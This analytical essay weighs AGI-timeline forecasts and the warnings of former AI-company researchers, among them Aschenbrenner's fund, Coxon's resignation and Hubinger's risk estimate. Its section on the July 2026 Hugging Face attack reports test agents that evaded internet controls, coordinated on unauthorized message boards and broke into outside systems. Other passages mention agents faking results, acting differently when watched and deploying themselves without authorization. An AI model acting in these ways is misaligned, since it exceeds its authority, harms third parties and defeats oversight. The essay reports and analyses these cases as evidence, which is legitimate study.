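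These positions are compatible, since OpenAI's claim was about a test and the foundation declined to draw a larger conclusion from it. It is reasonable to quote the higher score if unhobbling counts as progress, as Aschenbrenner believes, but the lower score is more useful for judging how the model performs without its developer's help.

Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. A high score on one test is weak evidence against his long-standing objection to relying on language models alone. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3 does not measure.

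OpenAI's plans suggest that Astra falls short of Aschenbrenner's definition too. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that target exactly and nobody else gets there sooner, Aschenbrenner's forecast will have been off by less than three months.

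The loose definitions will matter most if the result is close. Suppose that at the end of 2027 an AI writes all of a company's code and runs most of its experiments, while people choose the questions and check the conclusions. Aschenbrenner and Marcus could each quote a sentence from the same chapter, Aschenbrenner to argue that the AI does the work of an AI engineer, as he predicted, and Marcus to argue that it has not replaced a single researcher, let alone everyone who works remotely.

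Aschenbrenner complained that people were redefining AGI downwards until a very good chatbot would qualify, but critics can just as easily raise the standard each time a model meets it. Agreeing beforehand on an observable milestone would prevent both. The AI Futures Project's automated-coder milestone depends on a hypothetical choice, but it is much harder to reinterpret than "AGI".

### The investment fund

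Aschenbrenner had a financial stake in the thesis almost from the start. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, Axios (2024) already described him as the founder of an AGI investment firm. Buchwald (2026) reported in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* that his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, is based on the premise that AI will be the main driver of market returns over the next decade.

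The fund did very well for two years. By the end of June 2026 it had gained 439% since January, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B*. In July AI shares fell, banks demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell most of its listed shares to a rival, Citadel. It lost 65% in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). The fund was still up 88.5% for the year, because £100 that grows to £539 and then loses 65% leaves about £189, but anyone who invested at the end of June had lost nearly two thirds of their money.

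Borrowing explains much of the size of these swings. The German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) reports that the fund held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own capital. At that ratio, a 10% fall in the shares costs investors 40%, and a 25% fall wipes them out. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026) reports a gain of 270% up to the end of May, which implies that the fund rose about 46% in June. The German article reports that it then lost 67% in July. Nothing happened in those two months that could have changed the likely date of AGI by a comparable amount.

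The fund's gains show that Aschenbrenner saw the demand for chips and data centres before most investors did. But shares in those industries can rise because companies are spending heavily, whether or not the spending ever produces AGI. For the same reason, the fund's crash doesn't count against his forecast. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the construction he predicted was going ahead while the fund collapsed.

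Even the fund's holdings don't reliably show what he believes. In March, options that gain when technology shares fall made up 62% of the value it reported to regulators, but the filing did not reveal whether they were bets on a fall or insurance against one, according to Hindustan Times. *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (Singh, 2026) reports that by the end of September he had bought back into AI, with nine positions worth about $1.58 billion. All nine had fallen by mid-November, according to CNBC, as cited in NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026).

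In a letter to investors dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner blamed the fund's structure rather than his view of AI, though he conceded that being too early is the same as being wrong. He also made a new forecast. IBTimes UK reports that the fund expects Anthropic's revenue to reach a rate of $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or $420 billion on more cautious assumptions. Reuters had put that rate at just over $65 billion at the end of July 2026. It would have to double about every four months to reach $1.2 trillion, or about every six to reach $420 billion. Analysts expected revenue of $130 billion for the whole of 2027, which is not directly comparable but implies much slower growth. The fund's revenue forecast falls due at the same time as Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast and will be far easier to check, because Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November, now has to publish its accounts.

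## Warnings of catastrophe that have not been tested

Two months before William Saunders told the Senate when AGI might arrive, he compared OpenAI with the Titanic, but he gave no date for the disaster. Few researchers who warn of catastrophe when they leave an AI company give a date, so their warnings are much harder to test than the forecasts of AGI by 2027. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, was more specific than most, and outsiders can already check part of what he said.

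### Hinton, Saunders and Sharma

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. He told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but does not give the period or explain what would count as a catastrophe. The annual risk depends heavily on the period. Spread evenly, a 10% risk is about 2.1% a year over five years and about 0.1% a year over a century.

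Saunders said that during his three years at OpenAI he sometimes asked himself whether the company was more like the Apollo program or the Titanic. He said the Titanic's builders tried to make the ship unsinkable but neglected the lifeboats, whereas Apollo had enough redundancy to bring the Apollo 13 crew home after a serious failure. He was therefore criticizing OpenAI's preparation for failure more than estimating how likely failure was. According to Windows Central, he predicted a "Titanic disaster" that could involve large-scale cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, and he wanted OpenAI to delay new models while researchers looked for dangers. He accepted that nobody could develop AGI with zero risk.

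Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". In a passage quoted by Fortune, he said he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, at Anthropic and in society at large. In the passages the press quoted, he named no event, date or decision at Anthropic that he objected to, so it is hard to imagine what evidence could prove him wrong.

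### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, worked on pre-training rather than safety. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in 2026, and announced his resignation on 8 September in seven posts on X. He had been at Anthropic for four months, as he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), although NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, which quotes most of the posts, describes him as leaving after three years. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he still owned equity in OpenAI.

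Coxon gave up his equity, which suggests that he meant what he wrote. But four months is a short time to learn how a company makes its decisions, and he did not claim to have uncovered anything. In the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label of whistleblower, explaining that he was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

His posts and the interviews that followed contain at least four separate claims.

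| Subject | What Coxon said | Can outsiders check it now? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' beliefs | People building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Yes, if those people speak | Confirmed in substance for senior safety staff at Anthropic |
| The companies' conduct | They are racing, and "neither company is acting responsibly" | Partly | Others support the claim of a race; whether it is irresponsible is disputed |
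| The danger by 2030 | AI could in fact kill everyone by then | No | Untested |
| The end of 2027 | By then "things could be out of control already" | Not until then | Untested |

The first and third claims are easy to confuse because Coxon put the date in a sentence about what other people believe. He shares their fear, and told the profile's reporter that he was "definitely a doomer" if that meant someone who thinks people will die unless they change course. In the thread, however, he gave no probability of his own, but predicted that AI systems would "soon" be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

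He made the remark about 2027 to the Wall Street Journal. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as saying that the world is heading for "a lot of the most aggressive of these scenarios", in which control might already be lost by the end of the following year. This claim is about loss of control, not extinction. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, since the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure.

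The remark has a date, but it may still be hard to judge once that date arrives, because "could" allows for the outcome not happening and Coxon did not define "out of control". A defender might argue that OpenAI's agents were already out of control in July 2026, while a critic might refuse to count anything that people eventually managed to stop.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied to Coxon within a day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

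Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported both men's replies. Lichtenberg counts Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as a third Anthropic researcher. But according to the Hindustan Times profile, Benton had left for METR in late August, so he too was a former employee when he commented.

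These replies confirm that senior safety researchers at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. They are the best witnesses to their own beliefs, and nobody at the company has contradicted them. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that some sceptics suspect AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. That motive may explain some of what executives say, but it doesn't explain Hubinger's post well, because a company about to sell shares to the public gains little when an employee admits that it has no plan for its most serious problem.

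The replies do not fully confirm Coxon's sentence, because he wrote about the end of the decade and Hubinger's 10% covers the ten years to September 2036. If that 10% is spread evenly, only about 4.4% falls before the end of 2030. That is still enough to support Coxon's "could", but a reader of both posts may think Hubinger gave a 10% chance by the end of 2030.

"The people building AI" is also a large group, and Coxon himself wrote that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", which limits how far his claim can apply there. A broader measure is the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Nolan calls the 10% figure close to Hubinger's but gives no time limit for it, and a 10% risk with no time limit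 is a much milder view than a 10% risk within a decade.

Reports of what a whole workforce thinks are less reliable than a signed post. In November 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who described a common view inside Anthropic that people should one day give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejected the idea and said the article had confused it with automating particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios' follow-up, sets out both accounts. Neither the unnamed sources nor Amodei, who was speaking for himself, established what employees thought.

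Coxon also claimed that executives "express fear privately" and soften it for the press, but only he has described the conversations this is based on. Marks's remark about seniority is consistent with that claim, though Marks did not say that anyone was hiding their views.

### Amodei's reply and the charge of irresponsibility

Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that he then said Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticizing the speed of the whole industry. That account leaves out Coxon's statement that neither company was acting responsibly. Both descriptions can be true, because the most responsible company in an industry may still act irresponsibly. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, Coxon found Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought no company could develop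 AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon and Amodei disagree mainly about what to do. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei had just published an essay calling for companies to pace their work, which he wrote "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) contrasts the two lines. Amodei told CNN that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge of the technology. On this view, Anthropic lowers the danger by staying at the front. In his thread, Coxon had already attributed much the same reasoning to Anthropic and called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble".

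Marks agreed that companies are in a race, writing that they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some work after their models broke into other organizations' systems that summer, but Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

Whether this is irresponsible remains disputed. Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure would make it cut corners later. His complaint about Anthropic is therefore mainly that it is building such systems at all. A record of broken safety rules would not settle that complaint, though it would help settle the narrower charge of cutting corners.

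### From a belief to a danger

Hubinger's post is first-hand evidence of what he believes, but he offered no calculation to support the 10%. The fear of what comes next among people who work with the most advanced models deserves some weight. How much depends largely on whether they know something outsiders don't, and Coxon said he had no secrets to reveal.

The number of people who agree with a warning is also weak evidence for it. Researchers at these companies read many of the same books and learn from one another, so those who share a fear did not each reach it independently. Lichtenberg applies the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's concept of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the more than 100 million views of Coxon's first post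 are not evidence for it.

Some of his critics attacked the publicity instead. The Journal had its interview ready 18 minutes before the thread appeared, paddo notes, and several advocates of AI regulation shared the thread almost at once. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Even if they planned the whole launch, that would explain why so many people saw the warning but would not show whether it was true.

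Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made a more substantial objection. He admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future, and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang is not neutral, since Nvidia sells the chips AI companies use to train their models, but others have made the argument in more detail. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, argues in a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the case for extinction depends on contingencies nobody can now foresee.

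The objection to Hubinger's estimate is strongest when put in numbers. Suppose extinction requires that AI becomes far more capable than people, pursues aims its developers did not intend, is not stopped in time, and can then kill everyone rather than only do terrible damage. If each of these four conditions has a 56% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is about 10%. If each has an 18% chance, it is about 0.1%. No current measurement shows whether 56% or 18% is closer to the truth for any of the last three conditions, so a critic can reasonably call Hubinger's estimate a guess.

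The same example also limits the objection, because an 18% chance at each step is no better supported than 56%, and there may be more than one route to the same outcome. The fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity is also weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be alive to observe it if one had. The critics have a good case that nobody knows the risk to be 10%, but a much weaker case that anyone knows it to be negligible.

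### The attack on Hugging Face

Coxon and Amodei both referred to an event that had alarmed many people in the industry. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased internal research model.

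Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that AI agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorized. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents, which were meant to work in isolation, joined the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

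OpenAI had agreed only to an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research noted that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the investigation. The public has mostly OpenAI's own account of those events and of how its managers responded.

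That account is fairly critical of the company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged missing or failing to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. This supports Coxon's complaint about OpenAI's conduct better than anything in his own posts. It also resembles Saunders's complaint about lifeboats, although he had far greater harm in mind.

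Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not want them to. Before July 2026, a sceptic could have called such an attack science fiction. It shows that many AI agents can cooperate for days on something well outside what anyone authorized.

This evidence does not show that such agents would try to kill anyone, or that they could. OpenAI said the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Early reports suggested that they were looking for the test's answers, but METR's investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

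People who warn of extinction usually expect a very capable system to pursue some ordinary goal and treat people as an obstacle, without malice. The agents' lack of malice is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. They fit that description in pursuing a narrow goal to the detriment of other people, but they did not come close to seeking lasting power, and a company with ordinary defences got them out.

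How much the attack should change someone's mind depends on what they expected before it. Suppose a pessimist would have given a 60% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026, and a sceptic about extinction 30%. The attack would then favour the pessimist's view by 2 to 1, and someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give the pessimist's about 67%. But many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction had expected agents to misbehave in tests. If the sceptic had also said 60%, the attack wouldn't favour either view.

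### The arithmetic of a quiet year

A year without catastrophe is only slight evidence against the warnings. Suppose one person thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% a decade, another thinks it is 0.1%, and the risk is the same every year. On the first view, the chance of getting through one year safely is 0.9 to the power of one tenth, or about 98.95%. On the second, it is about 99.99%.

After a quiet year, someone who began with even odds between the two views would have odds of about 49.7 to 50.3. Dividing the first figure by the sum of both gives 0.9895 ÷ (0.9895 + 0.9999), or about 0.497.

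Further years without a catastrophe shift the odds only slowly. After ten such years, they are about 52.6 to 47.4 in favour of the second view. It would take about 66 years to reach 2 to 1, and about 210 to reach 9 to 1. Everybody still being alive at the end of 2027 would therefore be very weak evidence that the pessimists were wrong.

The people giving the warnings reject the assumption that the yearly risk is constant. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon drew the same distinction on CNN. If nearly all of the 10% risk comes after such systems exist, a year without catastrophe before then is no evidence against the estimate.

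This means that ordinary years cannot refute the warnings. A critic may find that too convenient, but it follows naturally from the claims themselves, just as a dry summer does not refute a forecast of winter floods. However, Hubinger's figure yields no near-term prediction that would distinguish his view from that of somebody who thinks the danger is imaginary.

Coxon's remark about 2027 is easier to test because it concentrates the risk in a short period. If he had given a 50% chance that AI would be out of control by the end of that year, and a critic had given 1%, an uneventful 2027 would move someone who began with even odds between them to about 34% for Coxon and 66% for the critic. Coxon gave no figure, so nobody can do this calculation for his actual remark. An uneventful year would also be evidence against his timing more than against his broader expectation of trouble. The warnings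 might themselves contribute to a quiet 2027 if they lead companies to slow down.

### Signs that could come earlier

The warnings describe a series of events, and some of the early ones are much easier to observe than the catastrophe itself. The most important of these is recursive self-improvement, which Hubinger said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. If the rate at which AI improves AI research levels off for several years, and people still make most of the important decisions, the main reason for expecting catastrophe soon will be much weaker. Rapid acceleration would strengthen that reason, but it would not show that the resulting systems were dangerous.

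A second test is whether companies can correct bad behaviour. Amodei told CNN that developers had mistakenly included some training environments that encouraged models to cheat and hack their way out. If agents stop exceeding their authority once developers remove those environments, the July attack will look like a fixable engineering fault. If models trained without them still exceed their authority, Coxon's fears will look more reasonable.

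These warnings are hard to test because a model may behave well only while somebody is watching. Coxon told Axios that models know when they are being tested and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Good test results would therefore need to be supported by evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. METR has asked that outside investigators be given access to the models involved in serious incidents and to their training data, which would help them find the cause.

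The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. A rising count would not mean much by itself, because companies are using many more agents and looking harder for misbehaviour. The number of serious incidents per million hours of agent work would be far more useful, if companies agreed to record it.

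It also matters whether people could shut down escaped agents. METR examined the internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to the notes in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, it found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorized deployments of themselves but could not make them very robust against a determined effort to shut them down. A later finding that agents could make such deployments very robust would be a serious warning sign, well before anyone was hurt.

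Amodei gave the warning with the clearest date. On 12 September 2026 he wrote in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers could check for that capability on an isolated network without waiting for an attack. If the best models of September 2027 are far from having it, Amodei will have overestimated how fast the danger was growing, and Coxon's remark about the end of that year will also look less likely to be right.

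## How selective memory distorts the record of former insiders

The twelve months in Amodei's warning end in September 2027, and by then few people will remember exactly what he or Coxon said. People may remember Coxon's remark that things "could be out of control" as a firm prediction if AI agents have just brought down much of the internet, or as a failed one if nothing much has happened. Psychologists have studied this kind of error since the 1970s, though not at AI companies.

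### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted as a classic. In the first experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then gave the probability of each of four possible outcomes.

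In Fischhoff's experiment, one group of students read only a description of an event. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how it ended, but each group read a different ending, so three of the endings were false. Students who weren't told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

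Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as if they had not known it, but their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points too high. When he asked another group to guess how uninformed students had answered, those who knew an ending overestimated by 8.7 points.

The ending also changed which facts the students thought important. Those who had read of a British victory gave much more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution than those who had read of a Gurkha victory did. Similarly, now that Microsoft has confirmed the GPT-4 test in India, a reader can easily see the Indian user's complaint about a rude chatbot as an obvious clue, which it was not in June 2024.

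People misremember their own predictions too. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. When asked up to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had happened. A dated post like Coxon's is therefore better evidence of what he predicted than anyone's later memory, including his own.

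Other researchers have not always replicated the 1975 results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists three attempts. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but the other two failed. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary, so nobody can correct a particular memory by subtracting a fixed amount.

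### Judging people by results

Knowing how a decision turned out can also distort judgements of whether it was sensible. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told 20 students about a physician who went ahead with heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

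Gambles with money produced the same pattern. In one example, the choice was between a guaranteed $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when it paid off and −6.5 when it didn't.

Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey questioned after the first experiment said the outcome should not affect their ratings, but it had. This result has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 among those who said outcomes should not count.

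Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues believed about India, and he has probably benefited from outcome bias. A former employee who repeated an equally well-founded rumour that proved wrong would now look reckless.

But Baron and Hershey thought outcomes could sometimes be relevant. The students in their experiments knew everything the physician knew. When people judging a decision don't know what the decision-maker knew, a good result is some evidence that the decision-maker had good information. Outsiders usually don't know what a former insider knew. In June 2024 they could not tell how reliable Kokotajlo's colleagues were, and Microsoft's reversal suggests that those colleagues were fairly reliable.

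### Almost right, or only early

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over many years and went back to the experts once the results were known. Many experts whose forecasts had failed still held the theories they had based them on, arguing that they had been almost right or that only the timing was off. Experts whose forecasts had come true seldom mentioned that they had almost been wrong.

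Such excuses can be reasonable. Someone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by just over one percentage point. Likewise, if AGI arrives in 2029, someone who predicted 2027 will have been much closer than someone who predicted 2050.

The defence that "only the timing was off" can excuse a forecast of AGI indefinitely. It is also weak when timing was the main point, as it was when Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI was on course for 2027. A forecaster who wants to use this defence later should say in advance how late would be too late. Kokotajlo has come closer to this than most by publishing a new median when he changed his mind, so his critics can measure how far he moved, which they cannot do with someone who only ever said "soon".

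Sceptics do much the same when they raise the standard after a model passes a test. They are more convincing if they said beforehand that the test did not measure intelligence.

### How often complaints hold up elsewhere

Checking how often similar complaints turn out to be true helps guard against giving a vivid case too much weight. The largest collection of figures comes from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems to employers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. In the median organization, investigators found at least part of the allegation correct in 44% of the cases where they reached a conclusion. For retaliation, the figure was 16%, although NAVEX calculated it by pooling the reports from all organizations.

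The 16% is a poor estimate of the chance that a dismissed researcher is telling the truth about retaliation, though somebody defending OpenAI or Google might quote it that way. It comes from internal reports, so the organization accused of retaliating usually decides whether it did. It also leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, and many disputes over a manager's motive probably end that way. Organizations' overall rates also vary, from 8% to 83% even without the top and bottom tenth.

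The figure for reports about confidential and proprietary information was 73%. Part of the gap must come from the kind of proof each charge needs, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's charge against Korbak, Balesni and Wang is far more likely to be true than their charge against OpenAI. A server log can show that an employee opened a file, but few records show why a manager dismissed someone. Both charges could also be true, since an employee may mishandle information and still lose their job for a different reason.

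Government figures are useful because the employer does not decide the cases they count. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 laws. According to ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013), the agency dismissed 1,665 complaints in the 2012 fiscal year, while employees settled 405 and withdrew 565. Dismissals made up 63% of these three outcomes. The numbers are old, but NBC New York's undated guide, *OSHA Whistleblower Complaints*, also describes the vast majority of complaints as dismissed.

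None of these results reliably shows who was right. OSHA classes a settlement as a positive outcome for the employee, but an employer may settle a false complaint because settling is cheaper than fighting it. The agency can also dismiss a true complaint without investigating it properly. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group for workers, examined 1,744 retaliation complaints from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic and found that OSHA had dismissed or closed 54% of them without investigation.

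Most of these cases also have little in common with a dispute at an AI company. Of the 3,649 cases that OSHA completed in the 2023 fiscal year, 2,688 fell under the general workplace safety law. Only 114 fell under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud against shareholders and fits Chatterjee's complaint better. AI researchers whose dismissals reach the newspapers also have more money, better lawyers and more job offers than most people who complain of retaliation. They may be less likely to make a weak accusation because they have more reputation to lose, or more likely because they can afford to.

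The base rates are a good reason not to believe an accusation of retaliation merely because someone has made it, but they are far too rough to outweigh even modest evidence about a particular dismissal, such as an email between the managers who decided on it.

### Treating disputed cases as a pattern

People who sympathize with departing researchers often cite the company's record. In June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, which they billed as the "most comprehensive collection to date of documented concerns" about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. They wanted to publicize these concerns and win reforms. They compiled the collection from legal complaints, social media posts, media reports and open letters, and Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that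 much of the material was already public.

Nolan does not mention replies from OpenAI among the sources, and the company did not respond to her request for comment. Readers of the collection should therefore look up OpenAI's answer to each item separately. The answer is sometimes important. For example, the 20% pledge looks plainly broken to anyone who has read only the complaint.

Even with every reply printed, a list of concerns would not show how often OpenAI behaves badly. If a company made 30 misleading statements and a watchdog listed them all, the list would be the same whether the company had made 40 statements in total or 4,000.

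The items also overlap. The critics of Altman whom Nolan mentions include Murati, Sutskever, Leike, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. Murati reportedly told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". So many senior people who had worked with Altman came to distrust him that their views carry some weight, but they had also worked with one another, the Amodeis founded a competitor, and Leike joined it. Their opinions are also not evidence of what Korbak did or did not tell an outside researcher in 2026.

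Commentators made the same kind of argument after the 2026 dismissals. Under the heading "Earned Skepticism", thezvi wrote that it was very reasonable to assume, until proven otherwise, that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers on a pretext. The post quoted Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee: "Once is happenstance, twice is coincidence, a zillion times is… OpenAI." In the same post, thezvi conceded that the company's description could fit anything from a pretext to misconduct that would have forced any employer to act.

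Sastry's joke counts disputed cases as losses for OpenAI. If people see Aschenbrenner's dismissal as a reason to suspect a pretext in 2026, and then see the 2026 dismissals as a reason to believe Aschenbrenner, they become more confident about both cases without new evidence about either.

### What a bad record does justify

A company confirmed to have made a false statement about one matter deserves less trust on the next, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose that denials are true 90% of the time when they come from candid companies and 50% of the time when they come from evasive ones. A reader who thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind should expect its denial to be true 70% of the time.

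Then one of the company's denials proves false. A false denial is five times as likely from an evasive company as from a candid one, so the chance that the company is evasive rises from 50% to about 83%. The reader should now expect its next denial to be true about 57% of the time, which is a substantial loss of trust but still better than even. A disputed denial would not change these figures, since nobody knows whether it was true.

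The calculation also depends on the same company having made both statements, which people can easily forget. Microsoft, not OpenAI, wrongly denied the GPT-4 test in India. The nearest thing to a proven falsehood from OpenAI may be Altman's assurance to Murati about a safety review, which she testified was untrue. Other people carried out the leak investigation, so that assurance has little bearing on its findings.

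Distrusting the company does not fill the gaps in an employee's evidence. A reader who disregards OpenAI's statements about Korbak still has only Korbak's own account. Korbak knows what he did and what people told him, but he can only infer why managers dismissed him.

The same reasoning applies to former employees. Kokotajlo's record on India and the exit agreements is a reason to put more trust in his future reports of what OpenAI did or what his colleagues said, but not in his predictions of when AGI will arrive.

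### Treating a revised forecast as a failed warning

Sceptics tend to remember the forecasts that slipped. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner ran the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The article's first sentence was more exact, reporting that Kokotajlo now thought AI systems would take longer than he had predicted to code autonomously and so speed up their own development. He had revised a forecast about programming, and his forecasts for the later stages had moved with it.

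The headline turned this into news about the end of humanity, but measuring how well AI writes code can't test that prediction. Someone can think superintelligence would be extremely dangerous whether they expect it in 2027 or 2034. Kokotajlo's revision weakened his forecast of when superintelligence would arrive, but his warning about the danger remains untested.

Readers who saw only that headline also missed that he moved his dates earlier again in April. Newspapers had a good story in January, when a well-known pessimist seemed to be backing down. The April change was smaller, in the opposite direction, and less interesting, but it was equally relevant to whether he had been wrong.

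### Counting the claims

Even someone who remembers every case correctly can get very different success rates, depending on which claims they count. Suppose former employees have made ten claims, of which three are confirmed, one is refuted, four are disputed and two are untested. Three of the four settled claims were right, a rate of 75%, but only 30% of all ten are known to be right.

Four of the ten claims have been settled, and three of those turned out to be true. Supporters will quote this as a rate of 75%, while sceptics will quote 30%, which counts the six open claims as false. The 75% is a fair estimate for all ten only if the open claims would turn out much like the settled ones, which is doubtful because a claim that a document can prove gets settled sooner than a claim about someone's motives. If all six open claims turned out to be true, the rate would be 90%, so the true rate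 is somewhere between 30% and 90%. NAVEX calculates its rate in the same way as the 75% figure, by leaving out reports with insufficient information.

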